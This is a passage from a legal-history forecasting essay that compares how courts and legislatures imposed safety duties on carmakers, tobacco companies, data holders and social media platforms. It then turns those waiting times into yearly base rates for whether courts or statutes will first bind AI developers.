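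According to Bunch and Kubacki, for example, carmakers did all the research behind the steering column standard, which addressed the kind of injury Larsen suffered, and considered it a good rule. They still complained about the standards as a whole. An October 1967 NZPA-Reuter news report, *Bid By U.S. To Cut Road Toll*, describes "a storm of protest" at the first standards, but most of them were going into 1968 cars, and the government was already proposing 47 more.

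California's SB 53 may be similar, since the largest AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks when it took effect. How early a statute passes is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes.

### The airbag dispute

With airbags, the agency asked for something that companies did not already want to sell. Most people in the 1960s did not wear seat belts, so regulators looked for "passive restraints", which protect occupants without their having to do anything. The two candidates were airbags and belts that fasten themselves. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, counted about 60 official notices on a single standard, number 208.

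| Year | Who acted | What happened to Standard 208 |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Transportation Department | Required seat belts in all cars |
| 1969 | Transportation Department | Proposed passive restraints |
| 1972 | Safety agency | Required them in the front seats of cars built after August 15, 1975 |
| 1974 | Congress | Banned a device that stopped the car from starting unless belts were fastened, and gave itself a veto over later rules |
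| 1976 | Secretary Coleman | Suspended the requirement, fearing public resistance, and proposed a trial on up to 500,000 cars |
| 1977 | Secretary Adams | Restored it, with all cars to comply by the 1984 model year |
| 1981 | Secretary Lewis | Delayed it by a year, after which the agency rescinded it |
| 1983 | Supreme Court | Ruled that the agency had not justified the rescission |
| 1984 | Transportation Department | Issued a new version that began with 10% of 1987 cars |

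Courts caused some of the delay. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit accepted that the agency could require passive restraints, but, as Mashaw and Harfst explain, it threw out most of the rule because the crash test was not objective enough. The starter lock, an interim option, survived. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned it two years later even though safety advocates thought it might save ten thousand lives a year.

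The agency lost six of the ten rulemaking cases that went to court between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which is hard to produce before companies have adopted it. During the same years the agency kept winning recall cases, in which it only had to show that a part had failed in more than a handful of cars, and it gradually shifted its effort to recalls. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that American legal culture distrusts rules made in advance but accepts penalties afterwards.

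Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes this. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the agency had continued to issue a substantial body of rules and that its recalls had not risen after its defeats in court. But he also counted an average of 49 final rule documents a year in the agency's first decade and 19 in its second. That decline fits the retreat up to the mid-1980s, though cost-benefit reviews and the Reagan administration's wish to help a struggling car industry contributed to the retreat along with the courts.

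The Supreme Court's 1983 decision had the opposite effect. The agency had dropped the requirement after learning that manufacturers planned to meet it almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could easily detach. Insurance companies sued, and the Court held that an agency must give reasons when it reverses itself and that this one had not properly done so. The 1984 rule followed and was phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief. All new cars therefore had to have some kind of passive restraint about twenty years after the first proposal. Congress specifically required airbags in 1991, and they became compulsory in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

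In the meantime, injured people went to court. In 1992 Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord. She was wearing her belts, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving it out. She lost in Geier v. American Honda (2000, text at FindLaw). A five-to-four majority of the Supreme Court read the common-law sentence that had helped Larsen as protecting suits that ask for more than a federal minimum. Standard 208 was a different sort of rule because the department had deliberately let companies choose among devices while the public got used to them, and a jury verdict requiring airbags in 1987 cars would have removed that choice.

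Several state supreme courts had allowed suits like Geier's before the U.S. Supreme Court blocked hers. The ruling implies that a clause preserving lawsuits in a federal AI law may not preserve all of them. If a federal rule gives developers a choice of safeguards, a company that picked the weaker one could cite *Geier* to argue that federal law blocks a suit over that choice.

### Tobacco: the first suits

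Safety duties for cigarettes took longer than those for cars, although the evidence of harm was far clearer. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published studies showing that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have been heavy smokers. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and a colleague produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on the animals' skin. The tobacco companies responded in January 1954 with a full-page newspaper advertisement in which they promised to support research and insisted that nobody had proved cigarettes caused cancer.

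Smokers began to sue that year, including Otto Pritchard, a Pittsburgh carpenter who sued Liggett & Myers. In 1962 a jury found that smoking was a cause of his cancer but ruled for the company, partly because he had accepted the risk. In Florida, the jury in Edwin Green's case also found that cigarettes had caused his cancer, but decided that the American Tobacco Company could not have known of the danger in time. These defenses made it hard for plaintiffs to win, because evidence that the company should have known of the danger could also suggest that the smoker knew of it and accepted it.

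The American Law Institute's influential 1965 restatement of tort law stated that ordinary good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful. Strict liability, which was about to help people injured by other products, was therefore of little use to smokers. Tobacco companies also refused to settle and fought every case to the end, so most plaintiffs' lawyers ran out of money before trial. For more than thirty years, no smoker won damages.

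### How the 1965 label protected the companies

The U.S. Surgeon General reported in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, soon adopted a rule requiring warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress blocked the rule with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required only that packets carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from January 1966. The Act prohibited any other mandatory health statement on packets and, for the next few years, any mandatory warning in advertisements.

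Congress revised the law in an Act of 1969, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. The Act strengthened the warning on the packet and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. It also rewrote the clause on state law. The 1965 clause had dealt with a required "statement", while the new one barred state law from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.

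Few people seem to have thought the cigarette labelling law applied to injury suits until Rose Cipollone's. She started smoking in 1942, developed lung cancer, and sued three tobacco companies in New Jersey in 1983. She died the next year, and her husband continued the case. In 1986 a federal appeals court ruled that the law barred claims that would interfere with it, so the jury could consider missing warnings only for the years before 1966. In June 1988 the jury found that Liggett, one of the three companies, should have warned her in those years. It also found her 80% responsible, so under New Jersey law she recovered nothing on that claim. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett's old advertisements had in effect promised that its cigarettes were safe. This was the first award of damages against a tobacco company in a smoker's case, but an appeals court set it aside in 1990.

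The Supreme Court decided Cipollone v. Liggett Group in June 1992. The controlling opinion considered, claim by claim, whether the underlying duty was a state "requirement or prohibition" of the kind the statute described. It held that a damages award can be one, because the threat of paying it changes what a company does. The statute therefore barred claims that cigarette advertisements after 1969 should have carried fuller warnings. Claims that a company had broken an express promise, lied about a material fact or conspired to hide the evidence could go ahead, because the duties behind them are not specific to smoking. The 1965 wording alone barred no damages claims.

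Cipollone's family dropped the case a few months later, after almost ten years. The Court had left them some claims, including fraud, but fraud is expensive to prove. They could no longer bring the simplest claim, that the company should have told her more, for most of the period in which the companies knew the most about the dangers of smoking.

Congress passed the car and cigarette safety laws barely a year apart. The car law expressly preserved the common law, and Gibson relied on that provision within eighteen months. The cigarette law had no such provision, and a few words added in 1969 removed a whole category of claims from state courts. June's Roundup decision for Monsanto used much the same reasoning about what counts as a "requirement". A forecaster reading an AI bill, including the current drafts on preemption, should probably give its clause on state-law claims more attention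 than the duty itself.

### The state suits and the 1998 settlement

A new kind of plaintiff changed the record of tobacco lawsuits. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because the plaintiff was a state rather than a smoker, the companies could not easily argue that it had accepted the risk. Internal company papers were also reaching the press and Congress that spring, and some showed that executives had long known nicotine was addictive. Other states then sued as well.

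In June 1997 the tobacco companies and a group of attorneys general announced a $368.5 billion deal that would have given the federal government power to regulate cigarettes and limited future lawsuits. Only Congress could enact those terms. The Senate took up a much tougher version, which failed in June 1998 when 57 senators voted to end debate, three fewer than needed. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately for a total of about $40 billion.

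The remaining 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers on November 23, 1998. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. They gave up cartoon characters, billboards, advertisements on buses and trains, branded clothing and paid product placement in films, and promised not to target young people. They also closed their joint research council and lobbying institute and opened millions of internal documents to the public.

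Courts in each state entered the terms as consent decrees, the closest historical match for the court events that the AI forecast counts. The decrees came 44 years after the first suits but only four and a half years after Mississippi's complaint. The shorter figure is the better guide if the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are more like Moore than Pritchard.

The court settlement did not require a safer cigarette, and it bound only the companies that signed. The states worried that smaller manufacturers would undercut those companies, so their legislatures then passed statutes making manufacturers outside the settlement pay into escrow accounts.

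### The FDA's authority in 2009

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes without waiting for a new law. In 1996 it declared nicotine a drug and issued rules against selling and marketing tobacco to minors. The tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Congress had never given the FDA this power. Among its reasons, the Court cited the weak labelling laws of the 1960s, which had also helped defeat claims by injured smokers.

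Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Barack Obama signed on June 22, 2009. The FDA could set standards for what goes into a cigarette, review new products before sale and restrict marketing. It could not ban cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine. The Act directly banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes, along with words such as "light" and "mild" that suggested a safer product. For the first time, federal law could require manufacturers to change the cigarette, 59 years after the studies by Wynder, Graham, Doll and Hill. This time Congress added a clause leaving state product-liability law untouched.

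## Data breaches and social media: how long safety duties took

The harm from a stolen database or a compulsive app is harder to see, and harder to trace to one company, than the harm from a car crash or a lung tumour. In some ways, digital businesses are therefore a closer guide to AI than carmakers or tobacco companies. California began requiring companies to report data thefts fifteen months after the break-in that prompted the law, but a duty to prevent such thefts took much longer to spread. Judges blocked many of the American statutes on social media, and lawsuits have produced the largest changes to the products so far.

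### The first breach notification law

On April 5, 2002, hackers broke into a California state data centre and reached the payroll records of about 265,000 public employees, including their Social Security numbers. Officials took a month to discover the break-in and about two more weeks to tell the employees, who included state legislators. Lawmakers passed a bill requiring notice of such breaches that summer, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect on July 1, 2003.

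The law covered any business that held unencrypted computer records combining a Californian's name with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a bank or card number along with its access code. If an intruder obtained those records, the business had to tell the people affected without unreasonable delay. The law set no standard for protecting the records.

Other states paid little attention to California's law until early 2005. ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal records to employers and insurers, had also been selling them to criminals who posed as ordinary customers. The FTC later put the number of people affected at about 163,000. The company first notified some 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. Attorneys general elsewhere demanded that it notify their residents too, and legislatures began copying the statute. More than thirty states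 had a notification law by the end of 2006. The governors of South Dakota and Alabama signed the last two in March 2018.

A forecaster could date the duty to 2003, when the first law took effect; to around 2005, when large companies probably began notifying customers nationwide; or to 2018, when the fiftieth state passed its law. The 2018 law made little difference to companies that were selling in every state.

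Congress never passed a general breach notification law. It passed laws for particular sectors, including a 2009 statute on health records. In December 2009 the House passed a broader bill, but it died in the Senate. Members kept disagreeing about whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals could sue under it. As more states acted, businesses increasingly wanted a single national rule, but consumer groups had less to gain from one.

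### Broken promises and weak passwords

The Federal Trade Commission began policing data security without a new statute, using its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It started with deception. In 2001 an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly sent a message that exposed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders to take Prozac. Lilly had promised them confidentiality, so the FTC could treat the leak as a broken promise, and the company settled in January 2002. The agency first argued in 2005, in a case against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, that weak security was unfair even if a company had promised nothing. California's AI safety law, SB 53, also starts by holding companies to what they have published.

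By early 2014 the FTC had settled about fifty data-security cases. Because the companies had settled, no appeals court had ruled on whether the agency had the power to bring such cases. The hotel group Wyndham challenged that power after the FTC sued it in 2012. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken the card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham's hotels stored card numbers in readable text and used passwords that were easy to guess. Wyndham argued that Congress had passed narrower laws on data security and so could not have meant the FTC to police the whole field. It also argued that nobody had told it what standard to meet.

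The Third Circuit rejected both arguments in *FTC v. Wyndham* in August 2015. The court held that a company needed only fair warning that its conduct could break the statute, and that Wyndham could hardly claim to lack that warning after the second break-in. Wyndham settled that December. It paid no money but agreed to security audits for twenty years.

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, did better in court. A billing manager had installed a music-sharing program that made a file on about 9,300 patients available to strangers. The FTC filed a complaint in 2013, and its commissioners later ordered the laboratory to set up a reasonable security programme. In June 2018, more than four years after LabMD had stopped testing, the Eleventh Circuit threw the order out. The judges assumed that careless security could be unfair, but the order did not identify any practice that LabMD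 had to stop or adopt, and a court can't punish a company for contempt if the order's requirements are unclear.

After LabMD, the FTC began writing more specific orders. A court order that simply told an AI company to make its chatbot reasonably safe might face the same objection, that it is too vague to enforce. An order that changes a product will therefore probably have to list specific settings.

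### Suing over a stolen record

A person whose card number leaks often loses nothing at first, because the bank sends a new card. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing, and they disagreed for years about whether a stolen record was enough. In 2011 the Third Circuit turned away workers whose payroll processor had suffered a break-in, since no one had yet misused their data. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit let customers of the department store Neiman Marcus continue their suit, reasoning that hackers presumably steal card numbers in order to use them. The Supreme Court was fairly strict in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers, but only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages for the false flag.

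Standing is no obstacle for a family whose child has died, but it would be a serious one for people who want to sue because a powerful AI model might cause a disaster.

State courts can set their own rules on who may sue, but plaintiffs there had a different problem, because no one had established a duty to protect personal data. In 2010 an Illinois appeals court rejected a suit by former Chicago school employees whose Social Security numbers had gone out in a mass mailing. The legislature had required only notice of a breach, and the judges declined to add a further duty. Legislatures had passed disclosure laws quickly, and defendants could now cite those laws as evidence that legislators wanted nothing more.

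A trial judge in Pennsylvania gave much the same reason for dismissing *Dittman v. UPMC*. Thieves had taken the personal and financial details of about 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital group and used some of them to file false tax returns. An intermediate court agreed with the judge, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed in November 2018. It held that an employer who requires workers to hand over such data and stores it on an internet-connected computer must take reasonable care to protect it, and that purely financial losses did not bar the claim. The decision bound only Pennsylvania's courts, and six months later Georgia's highest court refused to recognise a general duty of this kind. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so an AI company would find the Illinois argument harder to make in California.

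Courts were therefore slow to act on security, and so were most legislatures. California was the exception, with a separate law that required businesses to keep reasonable security for certain personal data from January 2005. About half the states still had no such law when Pennsylvania's Supreme Court decided *Dittman*. In 2020, California's privacy act began allowing individuals to claim $100 to $750 each after a breach caused by poor security, without proving any loss.

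State and federal agencies moved faster once a breach was big enough. The credit bureau Equifax disclosed in September 2017 that hackers had taken records on more than 140 million people. In July 2019, 22 months later, it settled with two federal agencies, including the FTC, and nearly all the states for at least $575 million, and accepted a court order to run a security programme with outside assessments.

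### From content to design

Section 230, the liability shield for websites, ended most cases about harm to social media users before discovery. One early plaintiff was a girl who had joined MySpace at 13 by claiming to be 18 and was assaulted by a man she met there. She argued that the site should have checked ages. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit treated her claim as a complaint about what MySpace had published and ruled against her.

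*Lemmon v. Snap* gave plaintiffs a way around Section 230. In May 2017 two 17-year-olds and a 20-year-old died in Wisconsin when their car reached 123 miles an hour and hit a tree. One of them had opened a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Many users believed the app rewarded them for passing 100, and the parents said Snap knew this. In May 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the parents' claim concerned Snap's duty as a product designer. The claim didn't treat Snap as a publisher, because Snap could have removed the speed display without reading or deleting anyone's messages. Snap dropped the feature the next month.

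Georgia's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2022, in a suit by a man hit by a speeding Snapchat user. Snap had argued, as General Motors did in Larsen's case, that it did not have to account for misuse in its designs. The court held that a maker can owe a duty to account for misuse it should have foreseen.

Design is easy to separate from content in a speed display but harder to separate in an endless feed, which holds people's attention only if the posts interest them. An appeals court could still decide that suits over such feeds are really about the posts.

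Many families began filing those suits in 2022, a few months after a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, released internal research on teenagers and Instagram. That October a judicial panel sent the federal cases to one judge in Oakland, and California's state-court cases went to another in Los Angeles. In 2023 the Los Angeles judge dismissed the strict product-liability claims but let the negligence claims proceed, so when a case reached a jury, the outcome depended on how carefully the companies had behaved.

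### The March 2026 verdicts

The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial was K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who started using YouTube at six and Instagram later. Her lawyers focused on endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. They also showed the jury internal Meta documents. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes one on the need to "bring them in as tweens". Meta blamed K.G.M.'s troubled home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

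The judge told the jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos because of Section 230, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). K.G.M. had to show only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, the same test that the burned heater buyer would face. After more than forty hours of deliberation, ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on March 25, 2026, one more than she needed. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, even though, according to YouTube's data, she watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average.

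A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading New Mexico consumers about the safety of its platforms, where adults preyed on children. The state's attorney general had brought the case under consumer-protection law.

New Mexico then asked a judge to order changes to the apps themselves. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety, and compared its platforms to factories that pollute. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, which will go to state programmes, according to Moon's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (2026). He also required a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18, warnings, hidden "like" counts and restrictions on AI chatbots.

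ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) describes large gaps in the order. It protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline. Federal children's privacy law, which Congress passed in 1998, prevents the judge from making Meta collect personal data from children under 13 to check their ages. Biedscheid also did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, reasoning that rival apps have the same features and that restricting only Meta's would harm the company. A legislature could have avoided this problem by restricting the features on all apps at once.

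### Appeals, and trials that did not happen

Neither verdict is final. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles trial judge refused to overturn K.G.M.'s verdict in June. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July and YouTube said it would follow, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta has also said it will appeal in New Mexico. A California appeals court will probably not rule on K.G.M.'s case before 2027. A published opinion on Section 230 and app design would bind the trial court hearing the ChatGPT cases.

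The later Los Angeles trials have produced no verdicts. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. was due before a jury in the summer, but Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled and R.K.C. dropped the claims against Meta. The next trial combined the cases of S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with both plaintiffs by the end of October. Snap agreed to terms on November 2, partway through jury selection, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026).

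Settling lets the companies avoid a possible verdict, and it also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view, according to Kitson's *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Evan Spiegel of Snap were both likely witnesses in the autumn trial. The terms are confidential. The plaintiffs' trial lawyer, Mark Lanier, said that teenagers needed "real design changes" instead of "case-by-case patches". Plaintiffs had filed thousands of suits by early November 2026, but only one private case had reached a verdict.

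States have done better than private plaintiffs, including in cases outside child safety. Kitson also reports that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in the autumn for deceiving the state's residents about their data in the Cambridge Analytica affair, which became public in 2018.

### The August settlement

Most of the states' claims against Meta were in the federal court in Oakland. The judge mostly refused both sides' requests for summary judgment, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, and set a trial before an advisory jury, whose verdict guides the judge but doesn't decide the case. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, on August 18, in a trial that was supposed to last until October. It stopped after eight days, a day after Instagram head Adam Mosseri testified, because Meta had agreed to settle with 52 attorneys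 general.

Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, probably because it counts a separate agreement with Texas. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also includes that agreement in its total. Meta will pay in yearly instalments over ten years, and it admitted no wrongdoing.

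Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes, which apply by default to users under 18 on Instagram and Facebook in the participating states. Most must stay in place for ten years. Teenagers get two hours a day across both apps, which they can extend only with a parent's permission, and the apps shut them out from midnight to 6 a.m. Direct messages are exempt from these time limits. Notifications go silent during school hours. Teenagers can also choose a feed not personalised by an algorithm and turn off autoplay, but neither is the default. Meta has a year to meet a set level of accuracy in sorting its users into under-13s, teenagers and adults.

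Meta's teen social media settlement gives an independent auditor access to the company's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are not otherwise binding (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). A judge approved the settlement within a day or so. A similar court-enforceable settlement over a chatbot would resolve the user-protection question in favor of the courts.

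How long courts took depends on the starting point. The K.G.M. verdict and the August settlement came about four years after the first wave of suits, and the settlement came less than three years after the states filed their own complaint in October 2023. Counting from the MySpace case, courts took about twenty years.

### Paying states to bind competitors

Meta's main complaint about the settlement was that teenagers would move to other apps, the same argument that had persuaded Biedscheid. Meta therefore releases about $5 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay a matching sum. If they do, Meta must also tighten its own limits. Bansal and Hendrix include Snap among the competitors that the settlement covers.

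After the 1998 tobacco settlement, the states passed statutes to deal with companies that had not joined. Meta instead offered the states a reward for getting its competitors to sign. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law, calls this a "bounty" and knows of no precedent for it. Keller's *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026) also describes the next deal, TikTok's September settlement with Alabama. Alabama receives $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok, which gives the state a financial incentive to see others accept TikTok's preferred rules.

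Alabama had sued TikTok only in 2025, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. Once one company has settled, another can evidently follow quickly, and Keller found that some of TikTok's terms repeat Meta's word for word.

The settlement's supporters mostly argue that it proves pressure works. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media credited damaging trial testimony and a pending California bill, so in his view moving Meta took both courts and legislators. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, another children's advocacy group, said that by asking a court to approve design rules, Meta had conceded that the law can regulate design. That is a good debating point, but other companies can still contest it.

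Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who had testified against the company, warned parents against reading the deal as an "all clear". Jennifer King of Stanford noted that it does not address infinite scroll, which was central to K.G.M.'s case. Meetali Jain, whose organisation, Tech Justice Law, sues technology companies, objected that the settlement relies on parental controls when the companies should make safe products from the start. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute was pleased about the auditor but expects the reports to stay confidential, so parents may never see the data. The deal also does not settle the suits by families and school districts, and the law professor James Grimmelmann doubts that it will slow them.

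The settlement is narrow, as its critics say, but it is more specific than any American social media statute then in force, and it covers nearly every state.

### State laws and injunctions

State legislatures started regulating social media before any social media case reached a jury. Many of their laws require platforms to check ages or get a parent's consent, so they regulate users more than products, as Connecticut's 1901 speed limits did. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged most of them under the First Amendment, arguing that they restrict what people may read and say.

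| Law | Signed | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| California Age-Appropriate Design Code | September 2022 | A judge blocked it in September 2023. An appeals court narrowed the block in 2024, and the judge issued a new one in March 2025 |
| Arkansas Social Media Safety Act | April 2023 | A judge blocked it the day before it was due to take effect, and struck it down in March 2025 |
| Ohio parental consent law | July 2023 | A judge blocked it in early 2024 and struck it down in April 2025 |
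| Florida limits on accounts for under-16s | March 2024 | A judge blocked it in June 2025, and an appeals court lifted the block that November |
| Mississippi age checks and parental consent | April 2024 | A judge blocked it in July 2024. An appeals court let enforcement begin a year later, and the Supreme Court did not intervene |
| California limits on personalised feeds for minors | September 2024 | An appeals court rejected most of the challenge in September 2025 |

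Judges were more receptive to these laws in 2025. One reason may be that in June the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Mississippi's law was probably unconstitutional, though he agreed to leave it in force for the time being.

Besides age checks, Mississippi's statute requires platforms to make commercially reasonable efforts to limit minors' exposure to certain harmful material. If that counts as a general duty of care, a legislature imposed one on social media companies about eight months before the K.G.M. verdict. But the duty concerns content more than design and covers one small state, so the lawsuits had a much bigger effect on the companies.

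The First Amendment may also explain why settlements have achieved things that statutes could not. A law that limits teenagers to two hours of social media a day is likely to face a constitutional challenge, but a company that has agreed to the same limit in a settlement has little reason to bring one.

### Congress, Brussels and London

The main federal proposal, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that affect minors. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February 2022. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, so the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025. House Republicans then circulated a draft without the duty of care. Congress did pass the narrower Take It Down Act in 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the subject's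 consent.

The European Union wrote a broad duty into law much earlier. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and from August 2023 the largest platforms had to assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case in April, and by August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, largely for breaking transparency rules. It had not yet fined any company for breaking the safety rules.

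Britain took longer to legislate. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017 after seeing large amounts of self-harm material online, and her father became a prominent campaigner. The government proposed a statutory duty of care in April 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The regulator, Ofcom, then had to write detailed codes before the duties could apply. The duties to protect children took effect on July 25, 2025, nearly eight years after Russell's death. Ofcom can fine companies that fail to comply up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

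## Turning the historical record into base rates

Courts established a duty of care for carmakers about 20 years after the first car sales, and federal safety standards followed 72 years after those sales. A forecaster can convert waits like these into one yearly rate for courts and another for legislatures, then compare them to get a rough first estimate of which will bind AI developers first. The estimate depends heavily on which dates the forecaster chooses.

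### Which dates to count

The open question about AI users concerns a general duty of reasonable care, so the historical statutes should be about as broad. A statute counts here if it put the safety of the whole product under a legal standard, either directly or through an agency with the power to write standards. The cigarette labels required from 1966 carried only one sentence, and California's 2003 data breach law only required companies to tell the victims, so neither requirement counts. For courts, the dates are those of landmark rulings, decrees and settlements: *MacPherson* for cars, the states' 1998 decrees for cigarettes, *Dittman* for stolen data, and the K.G.M. judgment and the Meta settlement for social media. The record excludes British and European laws because the forecast concerns American law.

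The count of years can start at the first commercial sale. That is about 1896 for cars and 1884 for cigarettes, when James Duke's factory in North Carolina began rolling them by machine. This starting point fits social media and data breaches badly, because social media users don't pay and people whose records leak may never have dealt with the company that lost them. The nearest equivalents are 2003 for social media, when MySpace launched, and 1995 for data breaches, when Amazon and eBay opened and shoppers began typing card numbers into websites.

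We can also start counting from the first injury lawsuit. *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles* (Glancy, Peterson and Graham, 2016, for the National Academies) identifies Mason v. West, decided in New York in 1900, as the first published decision in an injury suit over a car. An appeals court reversed it a year later. Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, victims of the ChoicePoint data breach sued in 2005, and the girl who was assaulted after joining MySpace sued in 2006.

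| Technology | First sale | First suit | Court duty | Statute | Sale to court | Sale to statute | Suit to court | Suit to statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1896 | 1900 | 1916 | 1968 | 20 | 72 | 16 | 68 |
| Cigarettes | 1884 | 1954 | 1998 | 2009 | 114 | 125 | 44 | 55 |
| Stored personal data | 1995 | 2005 | 2018 | 2005 | 23 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Social media | 2003 | 2006 | 2026 | None yet | 23 | 23+ | 20 | 20+ |
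| Total years | | | | | 180 | 230 | 93 | 143 |

A plus sign means the wait had not ended by December 2026. Mississippi's 2024 law comes closest to a general statute on social media, but it mostly concerns content, so the social media wait has a plus sign.

The choice of starting date matters most for cigarettes. Counting from the first sale includes the 66 years before the 1950 studies, when hardly anyone could have proved that smoking caused cancer. Counting from the first lawsuit leaves those years out, but it doesn't work when a legislature acts before anyone sues. California's law on reasonable data security, for example, took effect in January 2005, weeks before the ChoicePoint scandal broke, so its wait is zero.

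### From years to rates

The yearly rate for each route is

Rate = (events + 0.5) / total years of exposure

An event is the arrival of a duty, and exposure is the total time, across all the technologies, in which a duty could have arrived but hadn't. The rates below add half an event to each count. Measured from first sale, courts produced four events in 180 years, a rate of 4.5 / 180 = 2.5% a year, and legislatures produced three in 230 years, a rate of 3.5 / 230 = 1.5% a year. Measuring from the first lawsuit instead almost doubles the court rate, to 4.5 / 93 = 4.8% a year, and raises the legislative rate to 3.5 / 143 = 2.4% a year.

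Social media adds 20 or 23 years to the legislatures' exposure but no event. Statisticians call such a case censored, which *A transformer model for cause-specific hazard prediction* defines as knowing only that the event had not happened before a certain time. The usual example is a patient who leaves a medical study. Leaving social media out would discard two decades of evidence that general statutes come slowly, while entering 2026 as the year of a statute would record an event that didn't happen.

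The extra half event keeps the rate above zero when a record contains no events, since something that has never happened may still happen. Half is a compromise between adding nothing and adding a whole event. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) start from an assumption about unknown rates that adds nothing to the count, but they recommend adding a whole imaginary event and admit that this makes forecasts aggressive. The choice matters little when the record contains four real events but a great deal when it contains none, and nobody has yet won a ruling that establishes a general duty of care over a chatbot.

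### Which route arrives first

A hospital patient can die on the ward or go home, and whichever happens first ends the stay. Statisticians call this a competing-risks problem. If each outcome has a constant rate, the chance that courts come first within T years is

c/(c+l) × (1 − exp(−(c+l)T))

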